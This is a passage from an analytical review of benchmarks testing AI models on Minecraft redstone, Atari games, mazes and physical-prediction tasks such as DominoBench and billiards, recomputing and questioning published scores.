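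Adding lamps creates new problems as well as more work. Suppose one lamp is 18 blocks along the wire from the button and another is 5 blocks away. The signal fades out before it reaches the far lamp, so the model has to add a repeater. But a repeater delays the signal by at least a tenth of a second, and the lamps must come on within a twentieth of a second of each other. The model also has to put a repeater on the short wire to slow that signal down.

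Zhou and colleagues tested models from late 2025 and earlier, and published their results in April 2026. They ran every model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and repeated each test eight times. The best models levelled off at about 26%. The researchers then added two kinds of help, a hint naming the topic to investigate, such as "Signal-Strength-Decay", and a "scientist" agent that ran controlled experiments and wrote the results in a shared book.

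| Model | No help | With hints | With hints and scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0% | 52.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 51.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0% | 46.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% | 37.5% | 46.5% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models increasingly struggle to identify what they need to find out. They attribute the remaining failures, 36% for Gemini, to difficulty applying knowledge. In a typical failure on a 32-lamp task, the model placed repeaters backwards and cut off 24 lamps. Other circuits had wires that were too long or connected in the wrong direction, and some looked correct but didn't work.

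The hints may instead have raised the score by reminding the model of facts it already knew. Redstone followed its normal rules in these tests, and players have documented those rules thoroughly, so a model that reads "Signal-Strength-Decay" may simply remember that signals fade after 15 blocks. If so, the higher score is little evidence of its ability to ask good research questions. The scientist agent also had a basic Minecraft wiki, so some of its contribution may have come from reading. Zhou and colleagues plan to randomise the game's rules, which would test discovery much better.

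Level-five tasks strongly affect the figure for applying knowledge. They make up a fifth of the benchmark, and no model solved one even with all the help, so they account for 20 of the 36 percentage points by which Gemini fell short of 100%. On the other four levels, Gemini with full help succeeded in 80% of its attempts.

In one kind of task, a model must build a circuit that lights lamps in sequence, with gaps that alternate between one tick and two (a tick is the game's unit of time). The test accepts an error of one tick in each gap, so a model can pass at every level without controlling the rhythm, by building a circuit with equal gaps of two ticks.

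SciCrafter comes closer than the other tests to isolating experimental planning, which means choosing what to vary, interpreting the result and changing the design. For now, though, its scores also depend on knowledge of redstone. They are also a year older than the models that did well on Mine Odyssey, so they don't show whether current models still get stuck at the same point.

### An expert in the same game

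KradleBench, which the company Kradle announced in November 2026, tests models in real time across five categories of play. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall. An expert human player came second overall but first in combat.

Quick reactions matter most in combat, so the human lead there fits the results of Realtime-Bench, where people were far ahead of models on fast game tasks. Astra must have made up the difference elsewhere, so the overall ranking depends on how much weight combat gets. One expert's result is also weak evidence of how most good players would do. Running the test again with pauses would show how much of the human lead in combat comes from reaction time.

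### What a perfect score would leave open

Minecraft does not test whether a model can judge which block holds up a tower, or whether a heavy ball will push a light one aside. Its blocks carry no load, and its objects have no mass that a player could estimate from a collision. A model's scores on these tests, high or low, are therefore no evidence of whether it has the skills that Angry Birds and PHYRE demand.

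Minecraft includes some physics of motion. Ice is slippery, falls cause injury and arrows drop as they fly. In the dragon fight, the crystals stand on tall pillars, and a player shooting at one from a distance has to aim above it to allow for the arrow's drop. But Faldor and colleagues' milestone of ten destroyed crystals doesn't show whether an agent calculated the arc, corrected its aim after a few misses or climbed the pillar and hit the crystal by hand. A test of physical reasoning would have to ask the agent where each arrow will land before it shoots, then record the shot.

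## Which step fails in fast Atari games

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up at a wall of bricks. Suppose a screenshot shows the ball 74 pixels from the left edge and 80 pixels above the paddle. The player can't tell from this screenshot alone where the ball will come down. If the previous screenshot, taken a tenth of a second earlier, shows the ball 6 pixels further right and 8 pixels higher, the ball is moving down and to the left. After ten more such steps, it will reach the paddle's level 14 pixels from the left edge. A player who mistakes left for right will move the paddle to the 134-pixel mark, near the opposite edge of the 160-pixel-wide screen.

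A model can fail at a fast Atari game because it doesn't find the ball, misjudges its motion, chooses the wrong place for the paddle or moves the paddle at the wrong time. Atari games are useful for finding out which of these steps is weakest because their physics is simple.

### What the Arcade Learning Environment provides

Most research on Atari games uses the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs the original games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. Bellemare and colleagues built it to give a game-playing program the same picture a person would see, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, 60 times per second. The game-playing program has 18 actions, because the joystick has nine positions (the centre and eight directions), each with or without the fire button pressed. The reward for an action is the resulting change in score. The emulator advances only when it receives an action,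 so a slow model misses none of the game.

One frame looks much like the next, so researchers usually repeat each action for four or five frames. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes two other common adjustments. The console drew some objects only in every other frame, and the slow fade of old television screens kept them visible, so researchers merge neighbouring frames so that none are lost. They also supply several recent frames at once so the program can detect which way things are moving.

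Atari games have almost no randomness, so the same actions lead to the same result every time, and a program can score well by memorizing them. Machado and colleagues demonstrate this with the Brute, a program that records which sequences of actions scored well. In Space Invaders, it averaged 1,432 points, compared with 673 for DQN, a reinforcement learning program that chooses its actions from the screen. The researchers then added "sticky actions", which give the emulator a 25% chance at every step of repeating the previous action instead of the new one. The Brute's average fell to 148, while DQN's was 687.

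### Atari-GPT in 2024

*Atari-GPT* (Waytowich, White and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first tests of vision-language models on these games. Four models played Alien, Breakout, Frogger, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The models saw the current frame and the previous two, and the harness held each action for eight frames. Each model played every game four times, for 1,000 steps per run.

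GPT-4o did best, with a reported average of 23.2% of the human score. The average is only 12.5% under the usual human-normalised formula, which subtracts the random player's score from both the model's score and the human's. In Space Invaders, for example, GPT-4o scored 272.5 points, the random player 100 and the human player 575. GPT-4o's score was therefore 47% of the human score before normalisation and 36% after it.

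Waytowich and colleagues say they normalised the scores against the human ones but don't give the formula. Dividing each model's score by the human score reproduces the published averages for three of the models and comes within 0.3 points of the fourth, if 26 is first added to all the Pong scores to avoid negative numbers. The table compares these averages with those from the usual formula. The paper gives no normalised score for the random player, so its 12.0% comes from the same reconstruction.

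| Player | Published average | Usual formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4V Turbo | 18.4% | 6.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.4% | −0.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8.5% | −4.1% |
| Random player | 12.0% | 0% |

Waytowich and colleagues conclude that the models outperformed random play and showed a basic grasp of the games. That conclusion holds for the two GPT models in every game except Pong. Claude 3 Haiku played at about the random level overall, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse than random play in five of the seven games.

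To find out why the models scored poorly, Waytowich and colleagues showed them single screenshots and asked them to identify the objects, their relative positions, the best next move and the game. GPT-4o did well on everything except relative position, and the other models were also weak there. The researchers infer that poor spatial reasoning contributed to the low scores. But a single screenshot can't show motion, so the questions didn't test whether the models misjudged it. All four models did worse than random play in Pong, where the player has to intercept a moving ball.

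### How AtariBench runs and selects its games

*AtariBench*, published in November 2026, is a much more thorough test. It has 20 games: 11 shooters, four action games, three sports games and two maze games. The designers chose games that involve motion and that a person who knew the rules could understand from a 30-second clip.

The harness gives the model the current frame, its three latest turns and the three latest turns in which it scored, lost points or lost a life. The model writes a short thought and then one to ten actions. The game pauses while the model thinks and then carries out ten actions per second, so a model that writes ten actions plays for a second without seeing a new frame. In the shooter Assault, an enemy shot can appear and hit the player within 0.2 seconds. The number of calls Gemini 3.1 Pro made implies that it averaged about two actions per answer, so it saw new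 frames more often than the harness required.

Every run lasts 30 seconds, and the game restarts immediately if the player loses early. If runs ended with the last life, a cautious model would have more time to score, and one sentence in the prompt about staying alive could change the result. The designers count 30 frames per second, but the original games ran at 60. If they mean the emulator's own frames, a run covers only about 15 seconds of play on a real console.

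A setting is a model at a particular level of reasoning effort, and each setting plays every game ten times. Sticky actions are off, but memorisation is less of a danger because the models can't search for a winning sequence as the Brute did. The games start from the same state, so most of the variation between a setting's ten runs must come from the model itself.

A game can't rank models if they all score about the same. The designers therefore checked how well each game separates them, using three criteria:

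- The best setting has to beat random play by at least 0.8 standard deviations, and the difference has to be statistically significant.
- The top quarter of the settings has to beat the bottom quarter by at least 0.8 standard deviations.
- The differences between all settings, including random play, have to be statistically significant and explain at least 14% of the variation in scores.

Eighteen games meet at least two of these criteria, and the remaining two meet one. Comparing the top and bottom quarters is a weak test. If the designers chose the quarters by the same scores they then compared, luck alone would put the top quarter nearly 0.8 standard deviations ahead, even if the models were equally good. But each of the 18 games must also have met at least one of the other two criteria, which include significance tests. Most of the games therefore separate the models, although this doesn't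 show which ability makes the difference.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the vision-language models. For 16 of the games, the designers could also download a reinforcement learning agent that other researchers had trained on that game alone. These agents ranked first on 14 games. Their average rank was 1.19, which implies that they came second on one of the other two games and third on the other.

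The trained agents played better than the vision-language models, so the screen contains enough information for better play. This comparison doesn't reveal which step the models got wrong, because the agents had practised on these same games. According to Machado and colleagues, the usual training run of 200 million frames is about 38 days of play.

### Questions about seeing, motion and decisions

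To test the steps separately, the designers wrote multiple-choice questions about frames from ten of the games. In Fishing Derby, a perception question asks how many yellow fish there are. A motion question asks whether the deepest fish is swimming left or right, and a decision question asks which way to move the fishing line to catch it. The test has 20 perception questions, 20 motion questions and 10 decision questions, each with a short and a long prompt. Each model answered every version five times.

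Across the 11 settings in the main comparison, accuracy ranged from 61% to 100% on perception, 47% to 74% on motion and 48% to 94% on decisions. The table shows seven of these settings and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the designers tested separately because they used it to judge the other models' play.

| Model (reasoning effort) | Perception | Motion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (off) | 88% | 51% | 48% |
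| Gemini 3.1 Pro (low) | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 (low) | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 91% | 73% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (low) | 61% | 65% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 65% | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 88% | 93% | 98% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every perception question correctly but was right about motion only 60% to 69% of the time. Five answers to the same question are not independent, but even if each question counts only once, luck would produce a gap this large no more than about 2% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, had the worst perception of any model tested and did slightly better on motion.

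The decision scores are harder to interpret. The Fishing Derby decision question has two options, so a guess is right half the time. Its two motion questions have two and nine options, so guesses would be right about 31% of the time on average. If the other games are similar, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 48% on decisions is no better than guessing. A model can also answer the decision question without judging any motion if the fish is clearly to one side of the line, which may be how Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on decisions than on motion.

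More reasoning did not reliably help. Five models answered the questions at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level, overall accuracy rose for two models and fell for three, always by less than five points. These changes are too small to mean much with so few questions.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93% on motion, well above the 74% of the best model in the main comparison. This suggests that newer models may have largely overcome the weakness, at least when they only have to answer a question.

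### A model can register motion without reporting it

Models also misjudge motion outside games. *Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on videos of a single object moving left, right, up or down. Most scored close to 25%, which is chance level, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 53.5%.

Lee and colleagues then looked for the direction inside an open model, LLaVA-Video-7B. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one fact from a model's internal numbers. A probe identified the direction correctly 99.8% of the time from the output of the part that processes images, and about 95% of the time from the internal state the model uses to produce its answer. The model's own answers were right only 27.6% of the time, so it contained the direction information but failed to link it to the right answer.

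After training on 100,000 simple videos, the model answered 99.7% of similar questions correctly, although it did worse with realistic objects and backgrounds. A model that misjudges the ball in Breakout may therefore need training that links the motion it has registered to words or moves, rather than better vision. Outside researchers can't check this for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, because probing requires access to a model's internal activations.

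### What went wrong during play

A model that correctly answers questions about selected frames may still make mistakes in a running game. AtariBench therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol to review 300 turns played by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol found 106 failures and assigned one main cause to each.

| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Misjudging how something was moving | 32 |
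| Mispredicting where it would go | 9 |
| Bad decision or control | 27 |
| Misjudging where objects were relative to each other | 19 |
| Missing or misidentifying an object | 15 |
| Poor exploration or misunderstanding the rules | 4 |

In one Breakout turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the ball was moving down and to the right, when it was moving down and to the left. The model moved the paddle right five times.

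These results favour the view that models fail at seeing, if seeing includes judging motion and position. Of the 106 failures, 75 (71%) came from misreading the moving scene or predicting it wrongly, but only 15 of those involved missing or misidentifying an object. The results give less support to the view that scores measure physical reasoning, since only nine failures came from predicting a path wrongly. However, Atari games require little physical reasoning, so they can't show how often models would fail at it in Angry Birds.

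The category "decision and control" combines two of the steps in dispute, but a separate experiment provides some evidence about control. Two models played four games with only one action allowed per answer, which let them look again every tenth of a second. In seven of the eight model-game pairs, the scores didn't differ clearly from those with up to ten actions per answer. The exception was Breakout, where Gemini 3 Flash averaged 4.6 points with one action and 3.7 with up to ten. Committing to several actions at once therefore seems to be a minor problem.

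The counts depend on the judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which answered 93% of all the diagnostic questions correctly but only 88% of those about perception, so it may have misread some of the frames. It also relied partly on the players' written explanations, which may not match the real reasons for their moves. The sample had only five turns from one run for each model and game. Flicker may also have affected the results, because the description of AtariBench's harness doesn't mention merging frames to recover objects that the console drew only in every other frame.

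The designers also compared 50 failures by GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort with 50 at low effort. Bad planning from a substantially correct reading of the scene caused 3 of the high-effort failures and 12 of the low-effort ones. Misreadings of the moving scene caused 37 of the high-effort failures and 29 of the low-effort ones. At both levels, about 70% of the misreadings led to a bad action. More reasoning may improve the plan without correcting the misreading behind it, which would explain why it doesn't reliably raise scores. But these figures cover only failed turns, so they can't show whether more reasoning made either kind of error more or less common overall.

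### When old frames get in the way

A model needs earlier frames to judge motion, but they can mislead it about where things are now. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, GPT-5.4 wrote that a blue car was still to the chicken's right. The car had already passed to the left, but earlier frames in the prompt showed it on the right.

The designers tested this explanation on 28 turns in which a model had misjudged where objects were. They asked the model again, once with the original prompt, including the full history, and once with only the current frame and the instructions. Spatial errors persisted in 11 cases (39.3%) with the history and in 3 (10.7%) without it.

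The published odds ratio implies that the model erred only with the history in ten cases and only without it in two. If the history made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. Asking again with the identical prompt also removed the error in 17 of the 28 cases, so many of the errors were slips that the model didn't repeat.

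The history included in the prompt also affects how the model plays. The harness normally included only a few selected past turns. When it kept the entire run in the prompt instead, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to do nothing in 48.8% of its turns in the second half of Breakout runs, compared with 0.7% in the normal mode. This suggests that a score partly measures the software around the model.

### Play without pictures

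Small language models play Atari games badly even from an accurate text description, which suggests that seeing is not the only problem. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned 23 Atari games into text by reading object positions, scores and lives from the console's memory. Three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama3.1-8B, played for 1,000 steps at a time. In more than 90% of the scenarios, they scored less than 10% of what people scored.

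These models didn't have to see anything, so their failures came from later steps or from shortcomings in the descriptions. When Li and colleagues added a summary of the game's manual or a short record of expert play, scores more than doubled on average, which suggests that the models lacked knowledge of the games. But a score of 4% of human performance, when doubled, is still only 8%. Telling the models to reason step by step helped in only some games.

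The study's results may not apply to stronger models, which might make much better use of a description. The study also has no matching results from screenshots, so we can't tell how much the text helped.

More capable models also struggled in *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, which had them write programs to play games. Even when the programs were given perfect information about the scene, no model's program averaged more than one point in Flappy Bird, where the player has to time a bird's flaps to pass through gaps. When the programs had to use the models' own code for reading the screen, GPT-5.6 Luna's average score on 16 games fell from 0.255 to 0.013 and Qwen 3.6 Plus's fell from 0.600 to 0.052, on a scale where 1 is the best result by any model. Both perception and strategy were therefore weak, although writing code that finds a bird in an image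 is a different skill from seeing the bird.

### The newest models in mazes

AtariBench tested models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so its results can't show where the strongest models of late 2026 fail. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026) tested both newer models on 50 mazes seen from above. Nothing in the mazes moves until the model acts, so the study tests seeing, discovery and planning but not how well models judge motion.

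The model can turn, walk, pick things up and operate them, but the prompt doesn't explain what the objects do. Some mazes have keys that open doors of the same colour, and 35 have a switch that opens a gate. The designers can add or remove each kind of object without changing anything else. A search program calculates the fewest actions needed to solve each maze and, when a model fails, how far it still was from the goal.

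In preliminary trials on 15 other mazes, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts when they had a picture and a text description of the current state. Without the description, they succeeded in 5. The designers used only pictures in the main test because they wanted models to work out the effect of each action by comparing images.

| Model | Mazes solved, out of 50 | Forward moves that hit a wall |
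|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 82% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 52% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 1 | 51% |

The newer models rarely walked into walls, so they seem to have read the layout much better than the older ones. Astra solved 11 of the 15 mazes that had no switch, but no model solved any of the 35 that had one. In those mazes, the model has to stand on the switch and operate it to open a gate. Astra tried to pick up the switch 63 times and tried to operate the gate directly, as if it were a door.

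The study attributes this to a failure to discover how an unfamiliar object works. If so, better vision has exposed a weakness in experimenting, which is part of planning rather than seeing. This is plausible, but it rests on one kind of object, and the preliminary trials give some reason to doubt it. In those trials, models solved 25 attempts with a prompt that explained how every object worked and 27 without the explanation. The trials used older models and included the text description, so they don't show whether an explanation would help Astra, but they suggest that knowing what an object does isn't always enough to use it.

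## Whether models can predict what a scene will do

Predicting what a scene will do takes more than knowing what each object does. A game score depends on that prediction, but also on finding a promising action and carrying it out. In a prediction test, the model receives a push or shot that has already been chosen and only has to predict the result.

Comparing how well a model predicts with how well it plays can show what it has trouble with. A model that predicts well but plays badly probably has difficulty finding or controlling actions. If it plays well despite poor predictions, it must be relying on something else, such as trial and error or repeating a lucky shot, as GPT-4o-mini did at billiards.

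A good predictor can still be a poor player when few actions work. In Xu and colleagues' tests on PHYRE, the random player succeeded on 1.12% of its first attempts. Suppose a model could judge any ball placement with 90% accuracy, for good and bad placements alike. Out of 10,000 random placements, it would approve about 101 of the 112 that work and 989 of the 9,888 that don't. If it played the first placement it approved, it would succeed only about 9% of the time. A model could therefore score low on PHYRE even with quite good prediction and perfect control.

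Liang, Ku and colleagues (2026) object in *VisPhyWorld* that models can often answer prediction questions without producing any testable account of the physics. Their test has models write simulator code from the scenes they are shown. A simpler safeguard is to ask the same question about two almost identical scenes that end differently.

### Chain reactions in DominoBench

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) uses such pairs to test 30 models on still pictures. In each picture, a person labelled A pushes a ball and sets off a chain of three to five mechanisms, such as pits, pendulums, spiked seesaws and rows of dominoes. Each mechanism can kill one person, and the model has to predict who dies. The prompt gives the densities, the strength of gravity and the speed of the push, and a simulator supplies the correct answers.

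The full set has 854 pictures in 427 pairs. In one pair, a ball drops into the bucket of a seesaw with a stone counterweight at the other end. If the counterweight is 1.25 grid squares wide, the seesaw tips and its spikes kill C, but if it is 1.5 squares wide, C survives. Claude Opus 5.5 got both pictures wrong.

The calculation that decides a person's fate can be short. Suppose a ball with a radius r of 0.5 squares rolls down a slope 0.5 squares high towards a pit. A solid disc that starts at 1.5 squares per second and rolls without slipping reaches the bottom at

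v = √(1.5² + 4gh/3) = √(2.25 + 4 × 9.81 × 0.5/3) ≈ 2.96 squares per second

where h is the height of the slope. The ball clears the pit if its centre is still above the far corner when it touches that corner. It falls by its own radius in √(2r/g), or about 0.32 seconds, so it clears any pit narrower than

r + v√(2r/g) ≈ 0.5 + 2.96 × 0.32 ≈ 1.45 squares

A person crouching in a pit 1.25 squares wide would survive, and one in a pit 1.5 squares wide would die.

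Ferrara separately scores answers about the person whose fate differs between the two pictures in a pair. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures is right about that person exactly half the time. The table shows results for five models on the full set, with and without a hint that gives the deciding calculation but not its result.

| Model | Deciding person, no hint | Deciding person, with calculation | Both pictures fully right, no hint | Both pictures fully right, with calculation |
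|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75% | 81% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 80% | 39% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 85% | 16% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 88% | 13% | 49% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (open-weight) | 53% | 78% | 5% | 22% |

Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5, gave the same answer for both images in 50% to 69% of pairs. The six open models in *New Evidence, Same Choice* did so in at least 95.1% of image pairs when they answered without reasoning.

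Weaker hints helped Opus 5.5 much less. On a subset of 124 pictures, a hint pointing to the deciding step raised its accuracy on the deciding person from 59% to 65%, while the full calculation raised it to 91%. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates raised accuracy only to 64%, so misreading the picture explains few of the model's errors. Ferrara concludes that models fail to work out from the scene the number that decides the outcome.

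The full hint also contains information that the picture doesn't show, such as the ball's speed on arrival. A model can calculate that speed after a simple slope, but not easily after the ball has landed from a jump or hit another object. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra information.

The dominoes avoid most of this problem. A domino knocks over the next one only if the gap is shorter than the domino is tall, and both lengths are visible on the grid. Yet all seven closed models that ran the full set scored between 49% and 55% on these pairs without a hint. This is good evidence that they don't make this simple comparison without being told to.

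The hint didn't always help. With it, GPT-6 Astra improved from 66% to 98% on seesaws but fell from 93% to 72% on jumps, where it had been doing well by its own method.

These results cover close calls, where a person's fate differed between the two pictures. When the fate was the same in both, the four Claude models were right 85% to 90% of the time. Ferrara doesn't break accuracy down by length of chain, so it is unclear whether chains of five mechanisms are harder to predict than chains of three.

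DominoBench has no human result, and people might find its pairs hard too. In a different test, reported in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), people judged 68.7% of domino videos correctly. In *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025), people scored 84% on predicting collisions and the best model scored 40.2%, but the models tested are old.

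### Billiard balls that stay where they are

*BilliardPhys-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tests prediction from a single picture. The picture shows seven numbered balls, with an arrow for the cue ball's direction and a number for its speed. The model has to say which balls and walls the cue ball will hit within one to five seconds, and where every ball will be at the end. The physics is simple. Balls don't spin, collisions are perfectly elastic, and friction slows a ball by only about 0.1 metres per second over five seconds.

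GPT-5.5 came first in May 2026, with averages of 74% on ball collisions and 90% on walls. It placed 87% of balls correctly after one second and just over 60% after five. Accuracy generally fell as models predicted further ahead, but not for every model and task. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 82.5% on walls but reached 89.5% at five seconds, the best result of any model at that interval.

Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as scenes become more complex. But every scene has seven balls on the same table, so complexity depends mainly on the number of bounces and collisions, which grows with time.

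They call the models' main error "stasis bias", a tendency to predict no interaction when the outcome is hard to work out. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 20% on ball collisions but placed 78% of balls correctly after one second. Wang and colleagues describe such models as good at predicting the final state.

A much simpler explanation is that the model copied the starting positions. Only the cue ball moves at first, and about half the scenes contain a collision. Copying gets six of the seven positions right without a collision, and five if the cue ball hits one other ball. The average is about 79%, almost the same as Opus 4.7's score. Copying would also become less accurate with time, because more balls move.

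The collision scores are harder to interpret. A model that always answered "no" would be right for roughly nine balls in ten, so GPT-5.4's average of 16% can't be ordinary accuracy per ball. The score is probably based mainly on the collisions that happened. If so, the low score means the model missed most of them, which supports the idea of stasis bias.

GPT-5.4 Pro, which reasons for longer than the ordinary version of GPT-5.4 and uses about eight times as many tokens, did much better, averaging 78% on collisions. The ordinary version may therefore have had the necessary knowledge but not carried out the calculation, which would fit the DominoBench results.

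*PoolBench*, presented at ICML in 2026, tests whether models can play pool shots. Six language models read the balls' positions and chose an exact aiming angle and speed. The prompt explained how to find the point to aim at, but none of their 300 shots potted a ball. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, hit a permitted ball first on 54% of its shots. The models that predicted well in BilliardPhys-Bench weren't tested here, so the two results don't show that a model can predict shots well but play them poorly.

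### Do the parts of a prediction add up?

A model that predicts outcomes by understanding them should do better on videos where it also understands the motion. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet tested this with clips from Physion and Physion++, two sets of simulated videos. Besides their perception questions, they asked models where objects would move and how the objects were positioned relative to one another. The table compares a model's outcome accuracy on clips where it passed both physics sub-tests with its accuracy on the rest.

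| Model | Passed both | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 60.1% | 48.6% |
| VideoLLaVA-7B | 58.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 54.4% |
| VideoLLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| InternVL-4B | 47.8% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.0% | 51.7% |

Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that passing the sub-tests is only weakly related to predicting the outcome correctly. That holds for most of the models, but o1's gap of 11.5 percentage points is probably not due to chance, since the study used 2,110 videos.

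The paper also reports that most correct predictions came on videos where the model had passed only three or four of the five perception and physics sub-tests. This is weak evidence of shortcuts, because a model that rarely passes all five will make few correct predictions on the videos where it does, even if it gets all of those right.

CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects, includes predictive questions about what will happen next and counterfactual questions about what would have happened if something had been different. InternVL-4B answered 55.6% of the predictive questions correctly on videos where it got the counterfactual questions fully right, and 14.5% on videos where it got them fully wrong. GPT-4o did not show this pattern, scoring 37.5% on the first group of videos and 42.9% on the second. Some of these figures may be based on very few questions, since three correct answers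 out of eight would give 37.5%.

Newer models predict much better on CLEVRER. In *PhysMind*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 answered 51.3% of the what-if questions fully correctly, compared with 15.6% for GPT-4o and 9.8% for guessing. On Physion++, where the outcome depends on hidden properties such as mass and friction, GPT-5.5 scored 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

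PhysMind gives Gemini 3 Flash an explicit physical model. It reconstructs the scene from the video, estimates speeds, friction and relative masses, and calculates what happens next. Gemini's score on the what-if questions rose from 16.6% to 70.6%, mostly because of the physical model. On questions about what would happen next, however, PhysMind scored only 67.0%, while GPT-5.5 scored 85.7% on its own.

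A model that predicts as accurately as people may still do so differently. Li and colleagues trained small classifiers on V-JEPA2, a video model that doesn't use language. The model was right on 73.2% of Physion clips and people on 74.2%, but their majority answers differed on 26.4%. They suggest that the model relies on visible cues instead of simulating what comes next. The disagreement alone doesn't prove this, because the three vision models they tested (two for video and one for still images) differed from one another about as often, on 23% to 28% of clips.

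### ICPRL, a player with a separate predictor

*ICPRL* (March 2026) adds a predictor to a model that plays DeepPHY's games. Xu and colleagues build it in three steps:

1. They train a player from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open VLM. It first imitates successful games by stronger models, including the failed tries that came before each success. Then it practises PHYRE and I-PHYRE by reinforcement learning. The player produces a group of answers to each situation, and training favours those that do better than the group's average. Its earlier failures stay in the prompt, so it can learn to change course.
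2. They train a second copy of the VLM as a world model. It sees equal numbers of successful and failed actions and learns to give an action's chance of success and describe what will happen.
3. During play, the player makes 32 proposals. A search uses the world model to rate them and plays the one with the highest rating.

The table shows the effect of training separately from the effect of the added predictor. The PHYRE and I-PHYRE scores come from levels held out of training, and neither part of the system was trained on the other four games.

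| Environment | Random player | Untrained VLM | Trained player | Trained player and predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | 10.8% | 10.1% | 43.2% | 45.6% |
| I-PHYRE | 53.3% | 32.4% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Kinetix | 21.4% | 13.5% | 19.2% | 19.0% |
| Pooltool | 48.0% | 26.5% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| Angry Birds | 17.6% | 20.6% | 45.6% | 47.1% |
| Cut the Rope | 11.4% | 9.1% | 17.1% | 21.2% |

Most of the gain came from training the VLM. In Angry Birds, training added 25 percentage points, while the predictor added 1.5, equivalent to half a level out of 34. The predictor added the most in Cut the Rope, about four points. These figures don't support Xu and colleagues' claim that the predictor's contribution is pivotal.

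The search may give the predictor too little influence. At each step, it rates the action with the highest priority:

priority = Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the action's average rating so far, P is its share of the proposals, n is the number of times the search has rated it, and N is the total number of ratings. Suppose the player proposes shot A 16 times, shot B 4 times and no other shot more than 4 times. If the search starts with A and the predictor gives A no chance, A's priority is still 0.375 at the second step and 0.354 at the third, compared with 0.188 and 0.265 for B. The search stops when it has chosen the same action three times in a row, so it plays A without ever rating B. A search that follows these published rules can therefore play a shot that the predictor correctly rated as hopeless, though the actual program may differ from the rules.

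Xu and colleagues don't report how accurate the predictor is, but they show that training it matters, since untrained VLMs in the same role lowered scores.

The trained player shows some foresight in PHYRE, where it solved 14.6% of levels on the first try, compared with 1.5% for the random player. In I-PHYRE, it solved only 13.3% on the first try, compared with 23.3% for the random player, but 90% within ten tries. That looks like effective trial and error rather than accurate prediction. Xu and colleagues also take the Pooltool result as a sign of transferable physical intuition, because the trained player's score is more than double o3's. But the random player also won 48% of those games, and the trained player never won on its first shot.

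### Prediction and play in the same model

If models also predict badly when they don't have to act, poor control can't be the main explanation for their poor play. Most of these studies find that models do predict badly when the outcome depends on a calculation or a hidden property. The newest models do better, but even GPT-6.1 Sol got both pictures right in only 40% of DominoBench pairs. However, the studies mostly use different models and scenes to test prediction than to test play, so they can't show how much prediction and control each contribute to a game score.

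*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) comes closer by testing both in one model. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on pictures of block towers. One copy learned to judge whether a tower would stand, another to move a displaced top block to the centre, and a third to move a block on the floor sideways into line with the tower. The table shows the average reward after reinforcement learning.

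| Tested on | Trained to judge | Trained to move the top block | Trained to move the floor block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging stability (maximum 1) | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Moving the top block (maximum 20) | 10.6 | 20.0 | 0.04 |
| Moving the floor block (maximum 20) | −0.4 | −0.2 | 20.0 |

The copy that learned to judge stability could also move the top block fairly well without any practice, so prediction and action can support each other. Both tasks use the same pictures and depend on how far the block is from the centre. The copy that learned to move the floor block scored almost perfectly at that task, but its judgements of stability were no more accurate than guessing would be if half the towers were stable. A model can therefore learn where to put a block without learning to predict whether a tower will fall.

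## Whether game scores carry over to other physical tasks

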